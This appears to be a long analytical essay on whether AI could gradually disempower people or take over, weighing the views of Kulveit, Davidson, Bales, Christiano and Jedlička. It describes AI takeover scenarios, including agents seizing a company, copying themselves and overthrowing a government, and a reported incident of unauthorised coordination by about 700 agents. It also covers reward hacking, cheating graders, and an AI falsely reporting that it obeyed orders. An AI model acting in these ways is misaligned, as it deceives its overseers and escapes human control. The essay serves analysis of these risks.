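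A penalty of little more than 10 is enough to deter the state from cutting services that cost 10, however little it needs its workers. If AI raises the state's revenue from 100 to 1,000 and the services cost no more than before, cutting them saves a hundredth of the budget instead of a tenth, and a government might not risk angering even a few voters for that. Growth therefore makes the services more affordable, at least until shortages of land and energy make them expensive.

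Citizens who cannot vote can sometimes threaten to revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, models an elite that decides how much to share with everybody else. The elite shares exactly enough to make a revolt not worthwhile, so no revolt ever happens. The model does not include AI, but it implies that decades of good treatment do not show that a government would treat people well without the threat of revolt, because a selfish elite would have treated them just as well while that threat was credible. If automated police then made a revolt less likely to succeed, the elite could share less without provoking one.

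Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry most about rulers who no longer need them. Conscripts may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but drones would not refuse for that reason. *Crisis without Collapse* concedes that uprisings do happen, although its model predicts none. Real rulers do not calculate as well as the elite in that model. The tsars, for example, kept refusing concessions until the revolution of 1917.

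### Whether need made rulers generous

Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy grew from competition between states rather than from moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. He cited no historical research for this view in the interview, but the paper relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers conceded rights because they needed taxes and soldiers.

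The timing of some reforms fits the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. In February 1918, during a war that had required nearly everyone's help, Britain gave the vote to almost all men and to many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight in Vietnam was old enough to vote.

But needing people has also led those in power to treat them cruelly. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people and used violence to keep them working. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe, serfdom declined in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Being needed therefore seems to help people mainly when they can withhold what others need from them, by leaving, striking or voting.

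Schools are a doubtful example of states rewarding useful citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that states built schools because they depended on their people. But Paglayan argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach children obedience. Those governments did need something from their citizens, but mostly they needed them not to rebel.

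Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people's work, come closest to a real test. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) observes that monarchs or a few oligarchs control many mineral-rich economies, where labour's share of income is low and political freedom is rare. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not made them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began in the late 1970s, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries and could keep the money. If they are right, a government's need for its people's taxes matters a good deal.

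Norway is the usual counterexample. It saves its oil income in a national fund that benefits most of its citizens, and it is among the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway was a democracy with universal suffrage for more than half a century before it found oil, and it still pays for most of its budget with ordinary taxes. It is evidence that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would last if nobody's work mattered. Being a democracy first doesn't always help, either. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, and it became an autocracy while living on oil.

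Rentier states also don't always neglect their citizens' welfare. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman provide citizens with free schooling and health care and employ many of them, so *Position* (2026) is wrong to claim that most people there live in abject poverty, as it also claims of Venezuela. Saudi and Omani citizens have little political influence but live fairly well, so the Gulf monarchies illustrate relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The paper's proposed tax on the text that AI systems process would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, as these monarchies depend on oil.

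Qatar fits the premise even less well. Its citizens are a small minority of the population, and the country could run its gas industry without most of them, yet they are among the best-provided-for people in the world because the ruling family wants their loyalty and has plenty of money. Migrants do nearly all the work in private companies, but for decades they could not change jobs or leave the country without their employer's permission. Qatar needed these workers, but they had few rights because it could replace any one of them.

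Pensioners in democracies are another large group that receives a lot without working. Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. The old vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old one day. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz otherwise agrees strongly with Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that the link between paying tax and being represented matters much. He mentions Mitt Romney's complaint in 2012 about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax, all of whom could still vote against him. He thinks people are protected by what they could do if the system failed them, such as striking, rebelling or not being there to do the work.

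Pensioners, however, have children who pay taxes and staff the army, and who would object if the state let their parents starve. Young children and many severely disabled people have almost no leverage of their own, but they too have working relatives who would object. Institutions for disabled people were often appalling for much of the twentieth century, and improved partly because relatives and journalists campaigned. No country has yet had non-workers without workers to speak for them, so the treatment of these groups cannot show what would happen if nearly everyone stopped working.

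Duvenaud expects the politics of such a country to be ugly. People who live on a fixed public payment can gain only at one another's expense, "like a bunch of baby birds cheeping" for food. They would also have time to protest every day, and he thinks governments would restrict civil liberties to survive. Wiblin countered that people with free time and AI assistants would be better at politics than ever. Duvenaud answered that governments would crack down for that very reason, but he conceded that people might unite to demand a larger payment for all.

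### Owning property without being needed

Davidson's main objection is that people who lose their wages may still own assets. If AI systems earn nothing, their owners receive the income they generate. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Because a minority owns most capital, Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated, but among people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

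In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that owners can lose influence without losing legal title. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned most of the land and had the political connections, yet most of the wealth the revolution created went to others. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, but the king no longer decides how to spend them.

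Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. That makes the monarchy a better analogy for a takeover than for gradual disempowerment. The example of the landowners is harder to dismiss, since they lost most of their dominance without a revolution. But many of their descendants lived comfortably, so the example supports at most the relative version of the claim.

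Davidson also asked why property rights would matter more in the future, since capital income already depends on them completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The same person added that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Other participants noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, which again suggests that power would go to a few human owners.

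Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a one-time grant of capital, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without new payments each year. The scheme protects their absolute wealth better than their relative wealth. If capital returns 20 per cent a year, and ordinary people spend all their returns while the largest owners reinvest all of theirs, then after ten years the largest owners will have about six times as much capital as before, and everyone else will have the same amount. Somebody also has to enforce the law that protects the small investors, who by then own a much smaller share of the economy.

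In a response to the paper that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen makes a related point in favour of property. A single person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society hardly ever robs her. He expects checks and balances to continue, because AI systems in rival countries are unlikely to unite against people. Mowshowitz replies that the paper never assumed they would. Checks and balances among humans do little for monkeys, because neither side in a human dispute needs a monkey's support. Cowen's lone individual is also safer than people without leverage would be, because the law that protects her also protects millions of others whom the economy needs.

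*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states a formal condition for when law can protect people from an AI with its own goals. The AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, must exceed the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10, and the AI would lose 6 without their work and 5 in a conflict. The total loss is 11, so the AI does better by obeying the law. If robots take over most of the work and the AI's dependence falls to 2, the total falls to 7 and the AI does better by breaking the law. The budget example has the same structure, with lost revenue as the dependence and the electoral penalty as the loss from conflict.

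The condition applies only to an AI that wants what people have. According to the paper, an AI with insatiable goals would. The paper adds that laws need an enforcer, which would be either another AI, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. In one computed example, a small group that controls something the AI depends on stays safe until the AI is almost independent. That fits Davidson's expectation that a few people would keep their power longest.

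Another legal reply is that people keep their votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal identity through a special kind of company called an A-corp, argues that people can deal with most disempowerment politically because they will still elect representatives and regulate AI. This is true of formal authority, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters would no longer decide much through elections, even if elections continued. The reply therefore needs a reason to think that votes would remain effective.

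### Whether good advice would be enough

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could tax AI revenue more heavily as it grows, limit what AI systems may own, and require people to oversee critical decisions. They call such limits stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade them the more money they cost, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. They also suggest AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests as fast as other systems argue against them.

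Davidson has more faith in AI of this kind. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful, superintelligent assistants would warn them that they were about to lose control, and he thinks such a small group could then agree to stop. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Because the process is gradual, people would have years to respond with AI's help.

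Kulveit replied by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the American state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson answered that an AI aligned to the state should pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. He also wondered why officials who saw they were losing power would not change the AI's goals.

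*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an adviser's power by how far its messages can move the world from the course a person would otherwise have taken. This power ranges from none, if nobody heeds the adviser, to as much as it would have by acting directly, if the person always obeys. The paper defines the person's loss separately, as the gap between what she could have secured at the beginning and what she actually gets. An adviser can therefore have complete power over a minister who loses nothing, if its advice is good enough. Kulveit mostly discusses the adviser's power and Davidson the person's loss, which explains some of their disagreement.

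Truthful advice also does not help when people prefer something else. One of the paper's co-authors expects some leaders to accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each such bargain pressures rivals to make one too. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail, because there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains. In another reply, a participant in the discussion asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today.

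Davidson developed a version of the scenario in which truthful AI becomes hard to buy because customers like to hear that they are right, developers dislike products that criticise AI companies, and governments want support for decisions they have already made. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, since employees need accurate answers for their work and a company could keep a truthful model for itself.

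*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which Duvenaud co-wrote, examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, though these became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, which lends some support to Davidson's worry about flattery. The study covers individuals, often with personal problems, and cannot show whether a minister or a chief executive would make the same mistake when their own power was at stake.

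## Whether many AI systems would rule as one, and what human control requires

A minister who suspects that her AI adviser is steering her could ask another AI for a second opinion, but this helps only if the second system would detect the steering and report it to her. In many stories she would get the same answer, because a network of machines behaves as one ruler. A real society could depend on a single system, many copies of one model, or rival systems with different owners, and people would have different ways of protecting themselves in each case.

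### One system, many copies or rivals

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", one Machine does everything, so people who dislike how it treats them have no competitor to turn to. Their only bargaining power is what they themselves can offer or withhold. No other machine checks its work, and a fault can spread to everything it runs.

A single ruler might still have more reason than several to stay on good terms with people. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales cites research which found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade with each other, but that trade with many others can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. He suggests that trade with AI might therefore be most likely to keep the peace if there were only one advanced system. This assumes that the system needs something from people.

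Many copies of one model are harder to classify. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, which a company can run on thousands of computers at once. Each copy receives its own instructions, so one copy can negotiate for the buyer of a house while another negotiates for the seller. Whether copies would join forces against people depends on their goals. If training had given a model the goal of covering the world in solar panels, all its copies would work towards the same outcome. If each copy cared only about a high score on its own task, they would have no common goal, but they might still help one another cheat if that raised all their scores.

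L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI acted together against another company without authorisation in July 2026. However, OpenAI had set up restrictions to isolate them from the internet, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*. So agents can act jointly in ways their developer did not intend. But these agents came from one company and took part in the same evaluation, so they are weak evidence about rival systems. They also governed nobody, since they set no rules for people to live by, and no office or army carried out their decisions.

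People gain little from asking one copy of an AI model to check another. Both copies learned from the same data and probably have the same blind spots, and whatever leads one to hide something may lead the other to hide it too. People also can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere if every office they could turn to runs the same model.

Rival systems with different owners give people more possible protections. Bales points out that if no single system can defeat all the others, people might ally with some of them against the rest. Systems under human control, even weaker ones, could help people retaliate, which would make an attack riskier. If only some systems cared about human welfare, those systems might set up safeguards for people.

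Rivals can also agree at a weaker party's expense. Russia, Prussia and Austria competed for influence in Europe, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided Poland among themselves. Siam, by contrast, stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. People caught between rival AI systems could end up in either position.

Bales lists three things that affect whether AI systems would cooperate with one another: whether they can do the necessary reasoning, whether people have anything to offer them as allies, and whether they have better ways of making deals with each other than with us. The last might depend on trust, since one program might prove that it will keep a promise by letting another inspect its code, which a person cannot do. Bales also imagines an extreme case in which systems sign a binding contract to seize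 control together and use it for all their goals, though he notes that they would have to be very powerful and very good at coordinating.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes such a deal. In one of its two endings, American and Chinese systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1, much as Colossus merges with its Soviet counterpart, and in 2030 the successor kills almost everybody. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes this ending as an example of the forecasts he has doubted since 2018. The deal is possible, but the AI Futures Project chose to write it into the scenario. Nobody has yet observed advanced systems whose owners are hostile to each other in a position to make one.

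### Failing together without conspiring

Several systems can leave people unprotected even if they never cooperate, because they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three AI systems check a new tax program, and each misses a fault 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half of the misses come from a common cause, such as a misleading textbook that all three systems learned from. In half of the cases, the checkers fail together and all miss the fault 10 per cent of the time. In the other half, they fail independently and all miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. Overall, they all miss 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5 per cent, of faults. About 50 out of 1,000 faults now get past all three checkers, up from 1. A fourth checker with the same weakness would hardly help, because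 the common cause alone lets 5 per cent of faults through. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how often real systems fail together.

Craig Kaplan, who promotes his own design for a network of AI systems, argues that such a network would be safer because its members can check one another's work faster than people can think. Shapira reports in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that Kaplan puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks networks could reduce it to less than 0.01 per cent. Three independent checkers like those in the example would reduce the risk by about that much. With the common cause, it would fall only to about 0.5 per cent, roughly fifty times his target. Kaplan therefore has to show both that the systems work fast and that they fail independently.

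Independence is hard to achieve even when people try. In an experiment that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. When tested on a million cases, the versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

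AI models from different companies have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The questions had known answers, so the result does not show how often models would all miss a deliberate deception. But it suggests that buying from a second supplier gives less protection than it seems to.

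Owners can also share a supplier without thinking about it. In July 2024 a faulty update to one company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Competing airlines, banks and hospitals all had to stop work because they had bought the same product.

AI systems can make the same mistake without ruling as one. Suppose a parliament relies on three AI systems to check its laws, and all three overlook a clause that wrongly cancels people's pensions. None of the systems gains power from the mistake, but the parliament can't correct the clause because it never learns of it.

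### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

AI systems that did act together might still leave people with a good deal of power. Bales distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do, from power to act, the capacity to do many different things. Bales calls illegitimate power over another party domination, and it makes that party worse off by definition. But one party can gain power to act without making others worse off. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and her patients also become able to do more.

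The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns power to act. Money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, so almost any system that pursues a goal has a reason to acquire them. To conclude that people would have less power, one also has to show that AI systems would take resources people need or use their new capacities to control people.

An AI system might want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. According to Bales, these reasons apply only to systems of middling strength, because a weak system could not overpower people and a very strong one would have little use for their work and little to fear from their anger. The system would also have to gain more from control than from trade, which is less likely to make people fight back. Great strength therefore makes domination less likely, but a very strong system could still endanger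 people by taking their land and energy.

How much people would lose depends heavily on the scope of the systems' goals. A program that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for controlling a government, but one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever, might gain from controlling every government on Earth. Bales adds that large numbers of systems with modest goals could together take what people need, like locusts stripping a field. As in gradual disempowerment, this would require no joint plan.

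People can also lose influence over civilisation and still live well. Bales calls the loss of the ability to build a good life "incapacitation", and humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation "disenfranchisement". He gives an example of disenfranchisement without incapacitation, in which people keep most of the Earth and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and people have no say in what the systems do with it. Whether this should be called disempowerment depends partly on how much one thinks people should mind it.

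In 2024, Bales concluded that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require very strong assumptions, which he considered speculative. He guessed that AI would not seek power insatiably, partly because people would take precautions. Since then, AI systems have become much more capable, and companies use many more of them. Those changes support some of the assumptions he listed, such as that people will voluntarily hand AI a lot of power, but there is still little evidence about whether such systems would have goals of unlimited scope.

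### Three hard cases

It is often unclear who still has effective control, that is, who can notice a decision, change it and make the change stick.

Suppose a dictator runs his army through AI, and one day the system stops carrying out some of his orders but reports that it has obeyed. He has lost effective control, which his subjects never had. In Bales's terms, humanity is now more disenfranchised, because even one man's whims were a human influence on events. Bales leaves open whether this is worse and notes only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. Whether it is worse for the subjects depends largely on how the AI treats them and whether they had any real hope of outliving or deposing the dictator.

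In the second case, a parliament approves every AI proposal without reading it. This could be laziness or a real loss of control. If 600 members can each read 1,000 pages a week, together they can read 600,000. A parliament that receives 200,000 pages a week and reads none of them is neglecting its job, but it could still read them all. If it receives 6 million pages a week, its members can't read most of what they approve, however hard they work.

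Legislators already vote for bills they have not read. In December 2020 the United States Congress passed a bill of 5,593 pages within hours of seeing the final text. But its members could question the colleagues and staff who had negotiated it, and voters could remove those colleagues. If AI writes the bills, summarises them and answers questions about them, a mistake in a bill can go uncorrected in both the summary and the answers. A parliament could test how well its members still scrutinise bills by having someone insert harmful clauses into a few drafts and counting how many the members catch before the vote.

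In the third case, the public never votes AI out but still has the power to do so. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, then lost office after an election. Until then, an outsider could not have told from election results alone whether voters were satisfied with their government or unable to change it. The threat of losing may also have made the party behave better, in which case voters were influencing it all along.

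A vote against AI gives people effective control only if voters know what the system has decided and the result changes who or what makes the decisions. AI might undermine the first condition by shaping people's beliefs and preferences. Bales distinguishes this from disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar problems, since people could freely vote for whatever the AI had led them to want. Dependence on AI could undermine the second condition if years of delegation had left nobody able to take over. Replacing one system with another would not help if both were copies of the same model, so the public's ability to vote AI out depends partly on having a rival system that does not share the first one's faults.

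### Why Christiano expects a takeover soon

Paul Christiano sets a high bar for loss of control. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and determine what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, including President Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the first of his three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026 and published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said there is a "high risk" of this within three years.

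Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers and made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's AI centre, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

Christiano argues that because developers reward models for high scores, training favours whatever raises the score, including cheating that the graders overlook. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. A system that pursues scores in this way could come to treat the people who restrict it as obstacles. Christiano thinks the July incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover. He says none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

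He expects systems to become dangerous soon because AI has begun to speed up AI research. In the second lecture he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, and that machine learning research is similar enough for the same to happen there (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He also cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in the year to November (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). He thinks that if such progress continues, billions of systems could outperform the best people at everything within four years.

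*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario that relies mainly on copies. A group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the computer systems that society depends on, and finally overthrow the American government. This could work without rival AI systems making peace with one another, as long as they fail to stop it.

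People may not be united against the AI either. Christiano warned that a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that if a government then tried to shut the system down, people in the street might not know whether they were seeing an AI rebellion or an abuse of power by the government or a technology company. AI systems might therefore win without being perfectly united, if people were even more divided.

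Christiano's estimates concern different events and depend on different conditions. The September figures come from Infobae, the lecture figures from 80,000 Hours, and the last two from *Paul Christiano*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026).

| When | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None reported |
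| Lectures, November | Takeover, no date given | About a coin flip | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Lectures, November | Takeover within three years | "High risk", no number | Governments and companies respond realistically |
| Interview, November | Takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed |
| Interview, November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development does not slow down |

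The coin-flip estimate has attracted the most attention, but it assumes that developers take the fastest possible path. Christiano does not expect them to, so it isn't his forecast. He says that any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model to calculate one from and no set of similar past events to count. His one-year estimate may have changed less since September than it seems, because 4 per cent is already closer in relative terms to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

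### Reasons for doubt

Christiano's timing depends on AI improving extremely fast, and many informed people expect slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts the chance that AI systems will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Both think the world needs a plan in either case. But if Erdil is right, a takeover by superintelligence within Christiano's three years is unlikely because the superintelligence probably won't exist by then.

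Progress may be slower because current models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that this limits their usefulness, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030. If "AI as Normal Technology" is correct, even very capable AI would spread slowly through the institutions that matter most. Slow adoption would offer less protection against a takeover that begins with hacking, because intruders can break into institutions that haven't adopted AI.

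*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm who claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the July agents acted of their own volition. This does little to weaken Christiano's argument, because a system that persistently does whatever raises its score could be dangerous whether or not it has a will of its own. The essay itself accepts that software needs no autonomy to do terrible damage. Its advice to examine the actual paths to catastrophe instead of arguing about overall probabilities is useful.

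The AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out soon, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Christiano's main claim is about control rather than extinction. He thinks many people would probably die during or shortly after a takeover, but most could survive.

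The weakest step in Christiano's argument is probably the one from cheating on a test to ruling a country. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees with much of what Christiano says but suspects that many people do not believe an incident like the one in July could escalate that far. Bales's distinction between narrow and broad goals helps to explain why. A system that only has to get a high score today has no reason to run a country. It would have a reason if people could later discover the cheating and take the score away, and if the only way to be sure of preventing this were to take power from everyone who might try.

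Zvi Mowshowitz finds that path plausible but lists several ways it could end early. The system could get its reward and stop trying to control anything else, or it could hold back because a larger attack would be too risky. People might also notice something was wrong in time to fix it.

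## Whether people would let it happen

Noticing a fault in time helps only if people then act on it. Scenarios of AI rule assume that people don't act, because they fail to notice what is happening, notice but don't mind, or mind but cannot coordinate to stop it.

A town could lose control of its planning office to AI in three ways. Residents may not notice that AI is deciding planning applications, because the letters still carry the planning officer's signature. They may notice and be pleased, because a permit now takes two days instead of three months. Or they may object but fear that builders will move to the next town if theirs goes back to human decisions. A rule that every letter must name whoever made the decision would help residents who hadn't noticed, but not a town afraid of losing its builders.

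### Jedlička's case for resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist much more than the gradual scenarios allow. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he objects that the people in two of these scenarios hardly try to escape. One is gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. The other is a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Kasirzadeh compares this to slowly boiling a frog.

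He blames technological determinism. Its strong form holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology but still treats technology as the main influence. Jedlička grants that determinism is useful, since physical limits such as the supply of energy constrain every possible future. But he prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

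According to Jedlička, both scenarios include only feedback that speeds the process up. For example, if AI puts union members out of work, the union grows weaker, and employers can replace the remaining members more easily. Feedback can also slow a process down, as it would if the lay-offs brought to power a government that taxed automation. Jedlička overstates his case a little, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt. They treat it as weak feedback because they expect automated police to defeat it.

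Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process. One is interpretation, meaning that people react to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make its customers withdraw their money and so bring the bank down. Similarly, if the public blames AI for lay-offs caused by bad management, its anger will have the same political effect as if AI had caused them.

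Shared beliefs can lead people to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. But he also expects "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, to mobilise in its defence against "anti-AI radicals".

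Early decisions can also lock a society into one course. Britain settled its railway gauge by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects early choices about AI, such as which data to train on and whether to release models openly, to have similarly lasting effects. Lock-in could also preserve human roles, since a law that requires a human judge in every trial could become as hard to reverse as a habit of letting software decide.

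Countries will probably also differ in how they adopt AI. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Attitudes differ too. In a survey of about 64,000 people in 32 countries, summarised in *AI – friend or foe?*, people were more likely to see AI as a help at work than as a threat if they lived in a less productive economy, such as India or Indonesia, or trusted their government.

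Jedlička's last mechanisms are psychological. People can become attached to machines that seem to care for them. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. But people often try to recover a freedom they feel is being taken away, a response psychologists call reactance. One teenager may rebel against an AI carer that tells him when to sleep and whom to avoid, while his sister may prefer it to her friends. Jedlička thinks such differences could carry over into adult politics.

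These mechanisms could produce what he calls a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms the world. A social singularity would happen if people expected that point so strongly that they changed how they developed, used or governed AI. It could therefore come before the technological singularity, or even prevent it. A protest or a delayed regulation would count only if it was powerful enough to redirect AI.

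### Whether resistance would change the outcome

Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers of 1811 and 1812 and made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death, but the textile industry kept mechanising. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines from 1830 did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. English farms still mechanised later. The screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI, but they did not keep it out of film-making.

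Resistance has sometimes stopped a technology in one country. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its reactors by 1990. But Italy has since imported a good deal of electricity from France, which generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants. Similarly, a country that refused to let AI run its ministries might find that the foreign banks and suppliers it dealt with all relied on AI.

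Suppose AI takes away 10 per cent of people's remaining influence each year. Without resistance, they have about 12 per cent of their original influence after 20 years, and eventually almost none. If resistance wins back 5 per cent of their lost influence each year, their influence settles at a third of its original level, where the yearly loss and gain are both about 3.3 percentage points.

But people with little influence are also less able to resist. If the influence they win back is proportional to what they still have, they regain only 1.1 points a year at the one-third mark and keep losing ground. Near the end, their influence falls by about 5 per cent a year instead of 10, so resistance only delays the outcome. It would have to be more than twice as strong to stop the decline. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that resistance matters most at the beginning, while people can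 still strike, vote and refuse orders.

Jedlička concedes much of this. He writes that a defeated uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people may ignore warnings until it is too late. He adds that a highly capable AI might predict unrest and steer it. He also warns against relying on the fact that societies have often escaped from technological traps, because we are by definition among the survivors. His critique is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be smooth, since his account would fit a violent conflict whether people won or lost it.

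### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether people mind and, to some extent, whether they have noticed. Many people have noticed. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. But someone can worry about this in general without knowing that software turned down her loan.

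Some surveys suggest that many people would welcome a degree of AI rule. In January 2021, for its European Tech Insights report, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent in Britain were against. Two years earlier, only about a quarter of Europeans had told the university that an AI should make important decisions about running their country.

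People may have changed their minds in two years, but the questions also differ. The 2021 question combined two proposals, and someone who only wanted fewer politicians could say yes to both. Respondents also had to compare an imaginary algorithm with politicians they knew and perhaps disliked. The same problem affects surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that regularly questions people in dozens of countries online. In 2025 the project found that people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But chatbots have not had to make unpopular decisions such as raising taxes, and trusting one to answer questions about a rash is different from wanting it to set the health budget.

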